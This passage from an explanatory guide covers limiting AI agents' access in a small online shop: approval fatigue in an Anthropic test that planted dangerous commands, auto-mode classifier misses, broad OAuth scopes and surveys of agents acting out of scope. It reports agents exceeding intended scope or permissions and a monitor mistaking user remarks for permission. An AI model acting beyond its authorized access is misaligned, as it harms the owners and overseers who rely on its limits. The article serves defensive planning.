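That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are harmless but unwanted. A careful reviewer rejects all 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but will probably miss all 10 dangerous requests. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

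Anthropic has since run such a test. It had 1,053 paid testers use its programming agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, which had by then reached 97%.

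The result may not fully apply to a shop. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an owner does. A programming command is also harder to read than "refund $18 on order 1047". And Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own automatic check, auto mode. Still, the drop during a session is a bad sign for an owner who plans to approve 40 drafts a day.

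When Claude presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so comparing the two doesn't directly measure attention. But the comparison gives the owner a reason to try reviewing one list of the day's proposed refunds, with the amounts and reasons side by side, instead of a dozen separate prompts.

In the same experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so adding a tired reviewer would have helped very little. But the check is itself a model and can misjudge what the user wanted. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends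 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Access that accumulates

An agent can get into a business account without anyone deciding how much access it should have. Heaton points out that Microsoft 365 by default lets employees connect an app to their own work mailbox by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen. Staff may also be able to do this without an administrator in Google Workspace, Google's service for businesses. If the kitchenware shop uses Workspace, its part-time assistant might connect a personal agent to the shop's mail, and the owner might never know.

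The owner can look up every connected app in the Workspace settings and restrict Gmail to apps they trust. Heaton advises reviewing the apps first, because the restriction cuts off untrusted apps that people already use. He also warns against blocking everything, since staff may then forward work email to a personal account, where the owner has no control.

Many agents also let users stop a permission prompt from coming back, which saves a little time but widens the agent's permissions indefinitely. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Separately, 62% of users had either turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

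An agent's access can also grow without anyone changing the agent's settings. If an owner lets an assistant edit products for the Christmas season, an agent that uses the assistant's account may keep that ability until somebody remembers to remove it.

People granted more access than necessary long before AI agents. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis that found accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more access than they needed. These older figures cover conventional software, so they don't measure how much access agents leave unused today. They do show that excess access was already common when a program's needs were fairly predictable.

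### When no scope is narrow enough

Even a careful owner may have to grant more access than a task needs, because the platforms don't offer narrower permissions. The table compares some of the shop's routine tasks with the scopes they need.

| Task | Scope it needs | What else the scope allows |
|---|---|---|
| Refund one broken mug | `write_orders` | Refund or change any order from the last 60 days |
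| Correct one price | `write_products` | Change every listing and price |
| Reply to one customer | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` | Read the whole mailbox and write to anyone |
| Pause one advertisement | `ads_management` | Create campaigns and spend money |
| Report on last week's advertising | `ads_read` | Send records of web events to Facebook |

Only the last scope comes close to fitting its task. Programmers also have trouble matching permissions to tasks. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, an older type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can open. Summarizing the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools. GitHub also offers a finer token limited to one project, but the next task may be to fix the code, and the one after that may involve a different project.

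Sometimes no single permission is the narrowest choice. Xu searched the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for tasks that two permissions could each cover, where neither permission included everything in the other. This happened in about 3% of the Google tasks and 30% to 33% of those in Microsoft Graph, the interface apps use to reach Microsoft 365. To list Google Analytics accounts, for example, an app can use a read-only permission that covers 73 operations in three services or an editing permission that covers 148 operations in two. An owner worried about unwanted changes would choose the first, but one worried about how many services an agent can reach might choose the second. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face such a choice.

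An owner can't always tell from Microsoft's privilege ratings which permission is narrower. In Xu's study, either of two permissions was enough for one task. One covers 355 operations and the other 11, yet Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level.

One remedy is to start an agent with very few permissions and add more as each step requires them, as the Model Context Protocol recommends. In Xu's simulated Google workflows, this led about 99% of the time to the smallest set of permissions sufficient for the whole job. But if a person has to approve each addition, the method creates the repeated prompts that people stop reading.

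### What surveys say about agents exceeding their limits

Companies that sell agent security paid for two of the surveys on this question. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) prepared the more detailed one, *Agents Without Guardrails*, for Cequence Security. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at organizations that had at least 1,000 employees and were using or evaluating agents.

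Agents had acted out of scope at 65% of these organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. The 65% consists of 29% that reported a measurable effect on the organization and about 36% that caught the problem before it did material harm. The figure is a share of organizations rather than of agent actions, so a company with dozens of agents is counted after a single incident.

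The survey also combined two kinds of failure, since TechInformed reports that it covered actions outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access". If the shop's agent refunds the wrong order, it goes beyond what the owner intended but stays within its permissions, so a narrower permission or a cap might have prevented the mistake. If it refunds an order without permission to issue refunds, the system has failed to enforce its permissions. The 65% figure doesn't show how many organizations had each problem.

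Although 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. Some of the others may have granted about the right amount by luck, but many could hardly have known, since 47% had no reliable list of their agents. About 30% of trial projects had stopped or stalled, and many of their agents had real credentials that nobody removed. A shop can make the same mistake by trying an advertising agent for a week and forgetting to revoke its token.

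In the other survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organizations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which also sells security for agents, commissioned it. Neither survey is very informative about a two-person shop, which has far fewer agents but also no security team. They are reasonable evidence that large organizations commonly give agents more access than they need, but weak evidence of how often this leads to harm.

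### Limits that don't depend on attention

Supporters of broad access can use all this to argue that narrow permissions fail in practice. If the shop's agent asked for approval ten times a day and each request took the owner half a minute, the owner would spend about 30 hours a year on approvals. If the owner approved nearly every request without reading it, the requests would interrupt the owner's work but do little to protect the shop.

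This is a strong objection to relying on prompts, but not to limits that software enforces. A gateway that refuses any refund above $50 treats the first request of the day and the fiftieth the same way. A business needs these limits more when people are less attentive to permissions.

The owner can still weaken such a limit, for example by raising the cap to $500 on a busy evening and forgetting to lower it. Increases that expire automatically would prevent that. Making an exception take more than a click also helps. Anthropic's auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The shop could likewise have the owner issue any large refund in Shopify, where they would have to open the order and see what the customer bought.

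People will probably remove a limit that gets in the way too often. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, permission prompts had been pushing engineers toward turning the checks off. The owner should therefore base the cap on past refunds. If the shop issues 100 refunds a month and 25 exceed a $50 cap, the owner will soon be tempted to remove it. If only four do, the owner has to handle about one a week.
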